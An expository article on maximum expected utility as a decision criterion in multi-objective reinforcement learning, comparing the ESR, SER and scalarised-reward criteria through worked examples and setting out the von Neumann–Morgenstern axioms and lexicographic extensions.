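# Maximum expected utility as a decision criterion for sequential decisions under multiple objectives

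## What does the agent choose between, and what is its expected utility?

Maximum expected utility is a rule for making decisions under uncertainty. An agent (a person, a company or a computer program) that follows it gives every possible outcome a number, called its utility. For each option, the agent averages these utilities, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities, and then chooses the option with the highest average. The rule applies to a single choice with a single prize, such as a bet for money, but also to a series of choices by an agent that cares about several things at once. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir operator who, in releasing or storing water, has to weigh irrigation against floods, hydropower and navigation on the lake.

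The agent chooses between complete ways of behaving, from the first step to the last. Each outcome is a list of totals, one for each objective.

### Steps, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, models step-by-step choice as a Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. "Markov" means that the model assumes the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

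The rewards of one run add up to the return, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives after two steps adds 8.1 to the return. A γ below 1 keeps the return finite when a run never ends, provided the individual rewards are bounded. Short runs can use γ = 1, which adds the rewards without discounting. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) point out in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the discount factor does not come from the environment. Two agents with different discount factors may have different best policies for the same process, so a designer who picks γ is already making a judgment about which results are good.

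A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, the action to take or the probability of taking each action. A stationary policy looks only at the current state. A history-dependent policy, which many papers call "non-stationary", may also use the time and earlier events in the run. In an ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, some stationary policy without any randomness reaches the highest expected return, so memory brings no advantage (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026, *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*). With several objectives, however, a policy may do better if it also takes account of the rewards received so far, a result Hayes and colleagues credit to White in 1982.

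A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) differs from a standard Markov decision process only in that the reward at each step is a vector with one number per objective. Each objective's rewards add up separately, so the return is also a vector.

### A policy as a lottery

*Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a patient who wants a treatment that is both effective and comfortable. That patient makes only one decision, so a version with two steps and invented numbers is used here to introduce the remaining concepts.

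Suppose the patient takes a painkiller for two months and chooses each month between a mild and a strong drug. Each month gives a reward vector (relief, comfort). The mild drug always gives (1, 2). The strong drug gives (3, 2) with probability 1/2, when the patient tolerates it, and (3, 0) with probability 1/2, when it causes side effects. The outcomes in the two months are independent. There is a single state, "under treatment", and γ = 1.

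Now take a policy that one might call *careful*. It starts with the strong drug, repeats it if the patient tolerated it, and otherwise changes to the mild one. This policy is history-dependent, because the single state holds no record of how the first month went. Three things can happen:

| Month 1 | Month 2 | Return | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong, tolerated: (3, 2) | strong, tolerated: (3, 2) | (6, 4) | 1/4 |
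| strong, tolerated: (3, 2) | strong, side effects: (3, 0) | (6, 2) | 1/4 |
| strong, side effects: (3, 0) | mild: (1, 2) | (4, 2) | 1/2 |

The two right-hand columns give the policy's return distribution. Decision theorists call a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities a lottery. At the start of treatment, this lottery fully describes the totals that *careful* can produce. Choosing a policy means choosing one of the lotteries over return vectors that are available in the environment.

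Different policies can lead to the same lottery. Using the strong treatment in month one and the mild one in month two gives (4, 4) or (4, 2) with equal chances, and so does the reverse order. A criterion that depends only on the return distribution must rank the two policies equally. A patient who wants early relief will disagree, but the model can account for that preference only if it is built into the discount factor or added as an objective.

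Whether the full distribution of outcomes matters depends on how often the agent draws from it. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, give the example of a municipality choosing between a gas plant and battery storage to back up its solar farms. The choice affects both carbon emissions and the reliability of the supply. Because the municipality will build only once, an average over many hypothetical municipalities is a poor guide to the result it will get. Hayes and colleagues therefore argue that the decision must account for the full distribution of possible results.

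### Why the vectors do not settle the choice

With a single objective, all policies can be ranked by their expected returns. With several objectives, each policy's expected return is a vector. One vector Pareto dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. If each is higher than the other on some objective, neither dominates and the pair is unranked.

The usual practice is to compare policies by their average return vectors. In the treatment example, strong twice averages (6, 2), *careful* averages (5, 2.5), one month of each drug averages (4, 3) and mild twice averages (2, 4). Each policy gives less relief but more comfort on average than the one before it, so Pareto dominance eliminates none of them and doesn't determine which one the patient should choose.

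Even when one plan's average outcome Pareto-dominates another's, the dominated plan can be better for someone who will live through only one run. In the original example from Röpke and colleagues, plan A is equally likely to give efficacy 1 and comfort 0 or efficacy 0 and comfort 1. Plan B always gives 0.45 of each. A's average of (0.5, 0.5) dominates B's (0.45, 0.45), but A never gives a treatment that is both effective and bearable, so a patient who wants a balance has good reason to choose B.

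So to decide, the agent must also know how much of one objective is worth how much of another, and how this trade-off depends on the level of each. Neither the environment nor the vectors contain this information.

### The utility function and the rule

A utility function u supplies this information by assigning a single number to each return vector. Researchers usually assume that u is increasing, so that more of any objective is better when the others stay the same, but it can otherwise take many forms. Röpke and colleagues multiply their patient's two objectives, u(v₁, v₂) = v₁ · v₂. For a given sum, this product is largest when the two are equal. Plan B scores 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025, and plan A scores 0 whichever way the coin lands.

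The rule is to choose the policy with the highest

E[u(G)] = Σ P(G = g) · u(g),

where the sum runs over all return vectors g that the policy can produce. This is the expected utility of the return. The multi-objective literature calls it "expected scalarised returns", or ESR, since to scalarise a vector is to turn it into one number. The formula is the standard one from decision theory: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The usual defence of taking an average derives it from axioms about preferences between lotteries. The place of u in the formula matters too, because scoring each step's reward or the average return would in general rank policies differently.

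For *careful*, with the product as utility function, the three possible returns score 24, 12 and 8. Hence

E[u(G)] = ¼ · 24 + ¼ · 12 + ½ · 8 = 13.

The patient has six deterministic policies to choose from. The last one in the table, *contrary*, is the reverse of *careful* and repeats the strong drug only if the patient did not tolerate it.

| Policy | Return distribution | Average return | E[u(G)] |
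|---|---|---|---|
| mild twice | (2, 4) for certain | (2, 4) | 8 |
| one month of each, in either order | (4, 4) or (4, 2), ½ each | (4, 3) | 12 |
| strong twice | (6, 4) ¼, (6, 2) ½, (6, 0) ¼ | (6, 2) | 12 |
| careful | (6, 4) ¼, (6, 2) ¼, (4, 2) ½ | (5, 2.5) | 13 |
| contrary | (4, 4) ½, (6, 2) ¼, (6, 0) ¼ | (5, 2.5) | 11 |

*Careful* wins. Rolling dice to pick among these policies would only average their scores, so no randomised policy gets above 13 either. The comparison with *contrary* is the instructive one: the two have exactly the same average return and differ by two units of expected utility, because *contrary* runs the risk of two months of side effects and *careful* never does. (The existence of a winner is not automatic. Rodriguez-Soto points out that some utility functions have no optimal policy at all, even with finitely many states and actions.)

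The score of 13 has no meaning on its own, since multiplying u by ten and adding five turns the scores of 13 and 12 into 135 and 125 without changing the ranking of policies. Taking the square root of v₁ · v₂ keeps all single returns in the same order as the product does, but it breaks the tie between strong twice and one month of each, which now score about 2.96 and 3.41. A utility function for lotteries therefore has to capture the relative sizes of the differences in utility between outcomes, as well as the order of the outcomes.

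People's preferences need not change in proportion to the units in which an outcome is measured. *Preferences for attributes of oral antipsychotic treatments* reports an experiment in which people with schizophrenia chose between medications that differed in efficacy and side effects. The respondents made no clear distinction between gaining 0, 4 or 7 pounds over six months, but they wanted to avoid gaining 11. Better efficacy mattered more to them than weight in almost all comparisons, except that the smallest improvement in efficacy mattered less than gaining 0 or 4 pounds instead of 11. A fixed penalty per pound cannot represent this pattern, but a utility function can, because it can be flat up to 7 pounds and fall after that. Using numbers estimated from such choices as weights in gambles requires a further assumption.

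### Reward, utility and satisfaction

Everyday speech runs these three words together, and parts of the technical literature do too.

A reward is a signal that the environment gives at one step. In the example, (3, 0) records that a month on the strong drug brought relief and side effects, but not whether the month was good. Utility is a score for a whole outcome, here both months together, and it comes from the person whose preferences count. The same (3, 0) can belong to a run with a utility of 12, 8 or 0, depending on the other month.

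Ordinary reinforcement learning often uses a single reward both to define the environment and to express what the user wants. Hayes and colleagues describe an engineer who sets a penalty for floods and a bonus for power, looks at the resulting behaviour, and adjusts the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of an agent collecting gold nuggets of different sizes at different distances. Whether it goes for the small ones nearby or the large ones far off depends on both the reward for each nugget and the discount factor, and tuning these to get a desired behaviour is hard. They propose letting the rewards define the environment and using a separate utility function to define what the user wants from it.

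Utility is also distinct from satisfaction. A program that controls a reservoir can maximise expected utility without feeling anything. Even for people, the philosopher John Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, objects to using "utility" to mean a person's good or wellbeing. In economic theory, utility is by definition the value of a function that represents preferences, so one thing has more utility than another if and only if the person prefers it. Economists then began using the same word for wellbeing, and Broome thinks this double use led many of them into a substantive mistake.

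If expected utility measured wellbeing directly, a prospect would be exactly as good for a person as the average wellbeing it leads to, regardless of risk. One hour of something worthwhile for certain would then be no better than an even chance of two hours or none. Broome finds this implausible as a general claim, and nothing in the definition of utility requires it. He cites the economist John Harsanyi, who read such utilities as a measure of how much things matter to people, and replies that Harsanyi's argument relies more on the word "utility" than on the theory. On Broome's account, a patient can prefer a sure, moderate amount of wellbeing to a gamble with the same average and still maximise expected utility.

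## How does maximising expected utility differ from maximising expected reward?

With several objectives, a utility function has to turn reward vectors into single numbers at some point. The designer can apply it to each step's reward vector before summing, to the summed return of each run, or only to the average return over all possible runs.

| Criterion | Formula | What u scores |
|---|---|---|
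| Scalarised reward (RSR) | E[Σ γᵗ u(rₜ)] | the reward vector of each step |
| Expected utility of the return (ESR) | E[u(Σ γᵗ rₜ)] | the return of each run |
| Utility of the expected return (SER) | u(E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]) | the policy's average return |

Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, set out all three and describe RSR as the default approach in single-objective reinforcement learning. Applying u to each step gives an ordinary scalar reward, and any standard algorithm can maximise its expected total. For an agent with several objectives, "maximising expected reward" therefore means RSR, and "maximising expected utility" means ESR. SER is a separate criterion, and Hayes, Reymond and colleagues (2022), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, report that most multi-objective algorithms are designed to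 optimise it.

Papers use these names inconsistently. Dornheim (2022), in *gTLO*, uses "expected scalarized return" for a formula that scores each step separately, which is RSR. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) calls RSR "stagewise ESR" and warns that it differs from the version that scores whole runs. A reader can tell which criterion a paper means by "ESR" by checking whether the sum is inside or outside u.

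### The case where all three agree

Suppose u is a weighted sum, u(x) = w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … Then

u(E[G]) = w · E[G] = E[w · G] = E[u(G)]

E[u(G)] = E[w · Σ γᵗ rₜ] = E[Σ γᵗ (w · rₜ)] = E[Σ γᵗ u(rₜ)]

The top line shows that SER equals ESR, and the bottom line shows that ESR equals RSR. Each policy therefore gets the same score under all three, so the same policy is best under each.

The proof swaps the order of u and an expectation, then of u and a sum. Both swaps are valid when u is a weighted sum, but in general neither is valid when u is nonlinear. For example, let u be the smaller of two numbers, and take the vectors (10, 0) and (0, 10). Each has utility 0, so the average and the sum of their utilities are both 0. But the average of the vectors is (5, 5), which has utility 5, and their sum is (10, 10), which has utility 10.

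The usual algorithms also depend on being able to move u inside the sum, so that it applies to each reward separately. Many of them use the Bellman equation, which splits the value of an action into its immediate reward plus the value of whatever comes next. As Dornheim notes, this assumes that rewards add up, but when u is nonlinear, the scores of individual rewards do not add up to the score of the return. An agent that maximises ESR therefore has to score past and future rewards together, and the standard method works again only if the state also records the accrued return.

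A utility function described as "linear" may include a constant c added to the weighted sum. The constant raises every policy's SER and ESR by c, so it does not change any decision. Under RSR, the agent receives c at every step, so a positive constant favours policies that make the run last longer, unless all runs have the same length.

Weighted sums are convenient, but they ignore how evenly rewards are spread across objectives. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) treats each objective as the interests of a different person. With equal weights, giving one person 10 and the other 0 scores higher than giving both 4. The paper describes an imagined logistics company whose delivery agent neglects some locations. When its engineers raise the weights for those locations, the agent neglects others.

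### Three policies and three winners

Suppose a run has two steps without discounting, and the utility u is the smaller of the total rewards on the two objectives, u(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂). The agent can choose among three policies. Policy A gives (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability in the first step and nothing in the second. Policy B gives (4, 0) and then (0, 4). Policy C gives (1, 1) in both steps.

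| Policy | Possible returns | Average return | SER | ESR | RSR | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) or (0, 10), ½ each | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| C | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Best policy | | | A | B | C | A |

The last column replaces u with x₁ + x₂. Since that is a weighted sum, A wins it under all three criteria.

The other columns differ in what can make up for a shortfall. Under RSR nothing can, so both of B's steps score 0 because each contains a zero, even though every run ends in perfect balance. Under ESR a later step can make up for an earlier one, which helps B but not A. Under SER one run can make up for another, so A gets full credit for an average of (5, 5), which no run produces. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) describes the same contrast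 between SER and ESR, with good episodes offsetting bad ones only under SER.

As with the two treatment plans earlier, the policy with the highest ESR has a Pareto-dominated average. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* shows that this can also happen without taking a minimum, even in a one-step problem where u is concave and strictly increases in every objective.

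The painkiller example shows how the criteria divide policies that use the same two drugs. Its utility function multiplies total relief by total comfort. (Scores are comparable down a column but not across, because RSR multiplies monthly figures and the others multiply totals.)

| Policy | SER | ESR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| mild twice | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| one month of each | 12 | 12 | 5 |
| strong twice | 12 | 12 | 6 |
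| careful | 12.5 | 13 | 5.5 |
| contrary | 12.5 | 11 | 5.5 |

Under RSR, the patient should take the strong drug twice. A month on the strong drug scores 6 or 0, which averages 3, and a month on the mild drug scores 2, so the strong drug is better each month regardless of how the previous one went. SER scores *careful* and *contrary* equally because they have the same average return.

That limitation affects evaluation as well as training. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* studies agents that earn a game reward and take a penalty of 10 for each ethical violation. A plot of average reward against average violations, a natural way to report results, does not show whether an agent's behaviour is acceptable in each episode or only on average. Both averages depend only on how often, on average, the policy takes each action in each state.

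Tossing a coin to choose between two policies can also beat both of them under SER, but never under ESR. *AETDICE* (2026) gives a two-step MOMDP in which u adds the logarithms of the two totals. Actions a₁ and a₃ score log 9 each, and a compromise action, a₂, scores log 16, so a₂ is better under ESR. But choosing a₁ half the time and a₃ the other half raises SER to log 25, even though every individual run still scores log 9. A weighted sum with unequal weights picks whichever of a₁ and a₃ does better on the more heavily weighted objective, rather than a₂.

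ESR takes account of the spread of outcomes, and the shape of u determines whether spread counts for or against a policy. ESR can therefore favour a riskier policy than SER does. Hayes and colleagues give an example in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, with u(x) = x₁² + x₂². One lottery gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal chance, and the other gives (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1. The first, steadier lottery scores higher under SER, by 18 to 12.02, but the second scores higher under ESR, by 19.4 to 19, because squaring gives the rare 10 a high utility.

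The criteria also differ in what an agent can learn from a few runs. The utility of a single run's return is an unbiased estimate of ESR. For SER, the agent must first estimate the average return, and applying a nonlinear u to that estimate biases the result. Policy A has an SER of 5, but the estimate from one run is always 0, and the estimates from two and four runs average 2.5 and about 3.1. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops a method to overcome this kind of bias, which otherwise affects the estimated direction in which to improve the policy.

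### Different schedules for the same workers

Trained agents can also behave differently. Mertens and colleagues had agents assign three workers to three toxic jobs each day for 30 days. A worker's daily dose is (1 − skill) × toxicity, plus noise. The skills are 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2, and the toxicities are 70, 25 and 10. The utility function for RSR falls steeply once a daily dose passes about 25, while the one for ESR and SER falls around a monthly total of 400.

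The agent trained under RSR tended to leave each worker on the job that suited their skill. The resulting daily doses, 17.5, 10 and 8 before noise, are safe, but 17.5 a day adds up to 525 over a month. The agent trained under ESR moved people around and kept all three workers' monthly doses near 400, but sometimes exceeded the daily limit. Under SER, the agent rotated the two more skilled workers to protect them and left the least skilled one with the worst exposure.

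Mertens and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, and it should be treated as no more than that. They used three random seeds, a different learning algorithm for each criterion, and a different utility function for the RSR agent than for the other two. Some of the differences may therefore come from the algorithms or the thresholds rather than from where u enters the formula. However, the gap between a safe day and a safe month follows from the arithmetic alone.

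### One objective is enough

None of this requires several objectives. When the return is a single number, a curved utility function expresses an attitude to risk. Compare a sure return of 49 with an even chance of 0 or 100:

| u(x) | Sure 49 | 0 or 100 | Choice under ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 7 | 5 | sure return |
| x | 49 | 50 | gamble |
| x² | 2,401 | 5,000 | gamble |

Hayes, Reymond and colleagues use √x and x² as examples of risk-averse and risk-seeking utility functions. The square root is concave, so each further unit of return adds less utility than the one before. Rising from 50 to 100 therefore gains less utility than falling from 50 to 0 loses. With u = √x, the gamble has an expected utility of 5, the same as a certain return of 25, so the agent would give up as much as half the average return to avoid the risk. More generally, Jensen's inequality states that E[u(G)] ≤ u(E[G])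 for any concave u. Fan and colleagues apply the inequality to several objectives to show that a concave fairness score, averaged over runs, can never exceed the score of the average returns.

Where u enters the formula matters just as much. With one objective and a strictly increasing u, SER produces no risk aversion, even if u is curved, because u(E[G]) is highest wherever E[G] is highest. RSR adds a concern unrelated to risk, which is how the return is divided among payments. Four certain payments of 25 and a single certain payment of 100 give the same return, but with u = √x the four payments score 20 under RSR and the single one scores 10, so the agent prefers a smooth income to a lumpy one. A designer who wants caution about the total return and nothing else therefore needs ESR.

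For some utility functions, it's possible to read off how the agent trades average against risk. Kato, Nakagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Mean-Variance Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Expected Quadratic Utility Maximization*, use u(G) = αG − ½βG², with α and β positive. Since E[G²] equals the squared mean plus the variance,

E[u(G)] = αE[G] − ½β(E[G])² − ½β Var(G).

Of two policies with the same average return, the agent prefers the one with the smaller variance, and β sets the size of the penalty for variance. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) points out that exponential utility, by contrast, depends on all moments of the return distribution, including its skew.

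A utility function can also push an agent towards risk, sometimes unintentionally. Hayes and colleagues give the example of investment bankers before the 2008 crash, who kept their salaries whatever they lost and received bonuses that depended on their returns. Suppose the bonus is proportional to the year's profit and zero after a loss. A banker who is down 10 can take a sure gain of 5 or an even chance of gaining 20 or losing 30. The sure gain has the higher expected return, but it leaves the year at −5, with no bonus. The gamble has a 50% chance of ending the year at +10, which would earn one. If the banker were up 30, the sure gain would give the higher expected bonus, because the year's profit would be 35, against an average of 25 with the gamble. An agent that maximised expected return would take the sure gain in both situations.

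### Utility-based reinforcement learning

Because the same formulas cover one objective and many, Vamplew and colleagues propose treating both as one subject, which they call utility-based reinforcement learning. A problem in this framework consists of an environment that gives n rewards per step, a utility function u, and a choice of where to apply u. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the case where n = 1 and u(x) = x. A nonlinear u with n = 1 gives an agent that responds to risk, and n > 1 gives the multi-objective case. With one objective, a positive linear u only rescales the returns and doesn't change the best policy, so Vamplew and colleagues expect single-objective applications to almost always use nonlinear functions.

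Vamplew and colleagues use "utility" broadly in this proposal, to include measures of a whole return distribution, such as the average of its worst few per cent. Maximum expected utility, in the sense of maximising E[u(G)], is one part of their framework.

Their mining example shows what they hope to gain. A company can carry on as usual or put most of its workforce into exploratory digging, which might produce a lot more or very little. It has promised fixed amounts to its customers. If the company treats the contracts as a hard constraint, it rules out a breach that a large find would justify. A fine in the reward function covers the contractual penalty but may miss the lasting damage to the company's reputation. Reputation could be an objective of its own, but then somebody has to measure it. Vamplew and colleagues instead let the reward be the amount mined and write

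u(G) = d · G − c(G) · (p + h),

where d is the price per unit, c(G) is 1 if the company breaches its contracts and 0 otherwise, p is the penalty, and h is the estimated cost of the harm to its reputation.

Suppose the price is 1, the contracted amount is 80 and the penalty is 20. Normal operations produce 100 for certain, while exploration produces 220 or 40 with equal chance. Exploration has the higher expected reward, 130 against 100. Its expected utility is ½ · 220 + ½ · (40 − 20 − h) = 120 − h/2, which exceeds 100 only if h is below 40. The managers can therefore decide without an exact figure for the damage to the company's reputation, as long as they can judge whether it would exceed 40. In larger problems, Vamplew and colleagues want the agent to learn a good policy for each of many values of h, so that the managers can compare the policies before choosing one.

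The example works only if u is applied to each run. Exploration produces 130 units on average, which satisfies the contracts, so under SER the penalty never applies and exploration is preferred however large h is. Under RSR, u would apply to each day's output, and the company would pay the penalty every day the mine produced fewer than 80 units.

Their other example is an agent that should stop when it has enough, such as one of several agents that gather a shared resource. With several objectives, a designer can make the agent turn to something else once it has reached a satisfactory level on one of them. With a single objective there is nothing else to turn to, and a utility curve that merely flattens still makes more better than less. Vamplew and colleagues therefore suggest a function that falls again beyond a target ω:

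u(G) = −|ω − G|.

If the target ω is 10, a guaranteed return of 10 scores 0 and a guaranteed return of 12 scores −2. An even chance of 0 or 20 scores −10 under ESR, because every run misses the target by 10. Under SER, the same gamble scores 0, the best possible score, because its average return is 10.

The quadratic utility of Kato and colleagues contains a target of the same kind. Maximising it minimises the average squared distance between the return and ζ = α/β, so an agent that could earn more than ζ on average is driven to earn less. This is a drawback for Kato and colleagues, who want a high average return for a given variance, and they advise checking that the average return stays below the target. For an agent that should not take too much, the effect is intended.

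Vamplew and colleagues support their proposal with examples, not experiments. They also concede that a change to the reward could produce the same restraint. They still see a separate utility function as useful because an algorithm could learn policies for many values of ω at once, and people could see how the agent behaves with each target before choosing one.

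## When can preferences over return distributions be written as a utility function?

The examples so far began with a utility function and derived a ranking of policies from it. A patient or an engineer often has to work in the other direction, because they can say which of two return distributions they prefer but have no formula for u. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved which rankings of this kind are equivalent to maximising expected utility. Their theorem covers lotteries over any kind of outcome, and here the outcomes are return vectors and the lotteries are return distributions.

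X ≽ Y means the agent likes X at least as much as Y, X ≻ Y means it strictly prefers X, and X ~ Y means it is indifferent. The mixture αX + (1 − α)Y is the lottery that draws the return from X with probability α and from Y with probability 1 − α. It mixes probabilities, not returns, so an equal mixture of (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives each with probability 1/2 and never gives (5, 5).

Suppose the agent's ranking satisfies four axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Then there is a function u on return vectors such that, for all return distributions X and Y,

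X ≽ Y exactly when E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)].

The converse also holds, so a ranking that breaks even one of the axioms has no utility function of this kind.

The ranking must cover every distribution over the returns, including those that no policy in the environment can produce. Etchart (2002) points out that the axioms concern static choice, where the agent makes all its decisions before any uncertainty resolves. Choosing a policy at the start of a run is a static choice, because the policy specifies a decision for every possible situation.

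### The four axioms

Completeness means that the agent can compare any two return distributions. Pareto dominance is not complete, because it does not rank the painkiller returns (6, 2) and (2, 4). Having no ranking is different from being indifferent. A patient who is indifferent between the two should prefer (6, 2.1) to (2, 4) because it adds a little comfort, but a patient who cannot compare relief with comfort may still hesitate. No utility function can represent that hesitation, because u(6, 2) and u(2, 4) are numbers, so either they are equal or one is larger.

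Transitivity means that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Rules that ignore small differences in one objective often break it. Suppose a patient compares outcomes, written as (relief, comfort), by comfort when relief differs by 1 and by relief when it differs by more. This patient prefers (5, 2) to (6, 1) and (4, 3) to (5, 2), yet prefers (6, 1) to (4, 3). A utility function would need u(4, 3) > u(5, 2) > u(6, 1) > u(4, 3), which is impossible.

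Continuity means that if X ≽ Y ≽ Z, some probability α makes the agent indifferent between Y and the mixture αX + (1 − α)Z. Suppose a patient ranks (6, 4) above (6, 2) and (6, 2) above (6, 0). They would swap a certain (6, 2) for a gamble on the other two if (6, 4) were almost sure, and refuse if it were very unlikely. At some probability in between, they would be indifferent. The axiom rules out outcomes so bad that the agent would refuse any chance of them, however small.

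Independence means that X ≽ Y exactly when αZ + (1 − α)X ≽ αZ + (1 − α)Y, for every Z and every α below 1. Suppose the patient prefers *careful* to taking the strong drug twice, then learns that the pharmacy has a 0.3 probability of running out of the strong drug, in which case they will get the mild drug for both months whatever they choose. By independence, they should still choose *careful*, because their choice matters only if the pharmacy doesn't run out, and then it is the same choice as before. Many people violate independence in problems that the economist Maurice Allais devised, and there is a long-running dispute about whether that is a mistake.

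The independence axiom is what allows a ranking of return distributions to be written as an expected utility. The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* describes it as the axiom that forces preferences to be linear in probabilities. Without it, an agent may still give each return distribution a number and choose the highest, but that number need not be an expected utility. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) treats expected utilities as one class of quantities that an agent could maximise. Another is conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst part of the distribution.

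No utility function can represent conditional value-at-risk, as a small example shows. Suppose an agent ranks return distributions by the average of their worst half. A sure return of 4 scores 4, and an even chance of 0 or 10 scores 0, so the agent strictly prefers the sure return. Now mix each with a sure 0 in equal parts. The first becomes an even chance of 0 or 4, and the second gives 10 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0. The worst half of each is all zeros, so the agent is now indifferent, which violates the independence axiom. By contrast, an agent that maximises the probability of a return of at least 5 does satisfy the axioms. Its utility function u is 1 for returns of at least 5 and 0 for all others.

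SER usually violates independence as well. In the earlier example where u is the smaller of two totals, (10, 0) and (0, 10) both score 0, but their equal mixture scores 5. Under independence, the mixture should be no better than either.

### Building the utility function from choices

The proof also gives a recipe for finding u. It is easiest to follow when only finitely many returns are possible, as in the painkiller example. Fix the best return, here (6, 4), and the worst, (6, 0). For every return g, ask the patient for the probability q(g) that would make them indifferent between g for certain and a gamble that gives (6, 4) with probability q(g) and (6, 0) otherwise. Continuity guarantees that there is such a probability. Suppose the patient answers as follows:

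| Return g | (6, 4) | (4, 4) | (6, 2) | (4, 2) | (2, 4) | (6, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q(g) | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Now take *careful*, which gives (6, 4) with probability 1/4, (6, 2) with probability 1/4 and (4, 2) with probability 1/2. The patient is indifferent between (6, 2) and its gamble, so by independence they remain indifferent when the gamble replaces (6, 2) inside the lottery. The same goes for (4, 2). After both replacements, the lottery can only end in (6, 4) or (6, 0), and the probability of (6, 4) is

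¼ · 1 + ¼ · ½ + ½ · ⅓ = 13/24.

The left-hand side is E[q(G)]. This is an expectation because the chance of winning a two-stage gamble is the average of the chances at the second stage.

The same replacements turn *strong twice* into a gamble with a 12/24 chance of (6, 4). This gamble differs from the one for *careful* only in 1/24 of the probability, which goes to (6, 0) instead of (6, 4). By independence, the patient prefers the gamble with the better chance of (6, 4), and by transitivity they prefer *careful* to *strong twice*. Any two lotteries over these returns can be compared in the same way, so q serves as the utility function.

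These answers are the product of relief and comfort divided by 24, so the resulting ranking matches the one that the product gave earlier. In general, if f is any other utility function for the same preferences, it has to give g the same expected score as g's gamble:

f(g) = f(worst) + q(g) · (f(best) − f(worst)).

So f is q multiplied by a positive number and then shifted. The patient's preferences determine u completely once someone has chosen the scores of the best and worst returns.

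Rescaling and shifting don't change the ratios between differences in utility, and these ratios correspond to probabilities in gambles. On the patient's scale, (6, 2) lies a quarter of the way up from (4, 2) to (6, 4). The patient should therefore be indifferent between (6, 2) and a gamble with a 1/4 chance of (6, 4) and a 3/4 chance of (4, 2). An interviewer can check this by asking the patient to compare the two. If the patient isn't indifferent, either one of their answers was a mistake or their preferences violate an axiom.

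The axioms do not restrict the shape of u. It may have jumps, and it need not be increasing, although that is usually assumed.

### Safety first, then speed

Some designers want an agent for which no gain in speed can make up for a loss of safety. Suppose a delivery robot's return consists of a safety total, which is 0 normally and −1 after a collision, and a speed total, which is minus the number of minutes taken. The robot prefers the policy with the lower probability of a collision, and compares average times only if those probabilities are equal. This is called a lexicographic order because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter in which they differ.

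The robot prefers a safe trip of 10 minutes to a safe trip of 20 minutes, and it prefers both to a collision. If it must choose between a certain 20-minute trip and a gamble between the 10-minute trip and a collision, it chooses the 20-minute trip whenever the probability of a collision is above zero, however small. When that probability is zero, it prefers the gamble. No collision probability makes it indifferent, so continuity fails. If the fast trip has utility 1 and a collision has utility 0, the slow trip's utility would have to be below 1 and also above every number below 1, which is impossible for a real number.

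If both objectives vary continuously, no utility function can represent this order, even for returns that are certain. Suppose safety is the smallest distance the robot kept from any pedestrian. For each distance d, u must score a fast trip higher than a slow one, which leaves a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different distances cannot overlap, since any trip at a greater distance beats every trip at a smaller one. Each gap contains a rational number, so there would have to be at least as many rational numbers as distances. This is impossible because the rational numbers can be listed one after another and the distances cannot. Rodriguez-Soto refers to the economist Gérard Debreu for the formal proof.

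In 1954, Melvin Hausner dropped the continuity axiom and kept the other three. He showed that, with finitely many outcomes, the agent still maximises expected utility, but its utility is a list of numbers in order of priority. The agent compares the lists of expected values lexicographically. A list with one entry is the von Neumann–Morgenstern case. Without changing the agent's preferences, the designer can rescale and shift each entry, and can also add any multiple of a higher-priority entry to a lower one, because the lower entry counts only when the higher ones are tied.

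Hausner's theorem leaves open how long the list has to be. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on it by identifying a condition under which two entries are enough. The paper's "Safety First" axiom posits one unsafe outcome such that any lottery with a positive chance of it is worse than every safe lottery. Continuity still holds among safe lotteries. A safe outcome o then has utility (0, u′(o)), where u′ is an ordinary utility function, and the unsafe outcome has utility (−1, 0). The first entry of a lottery's average utility is minus the probability of the unsafe outcome, so the agent minimises that probability first.

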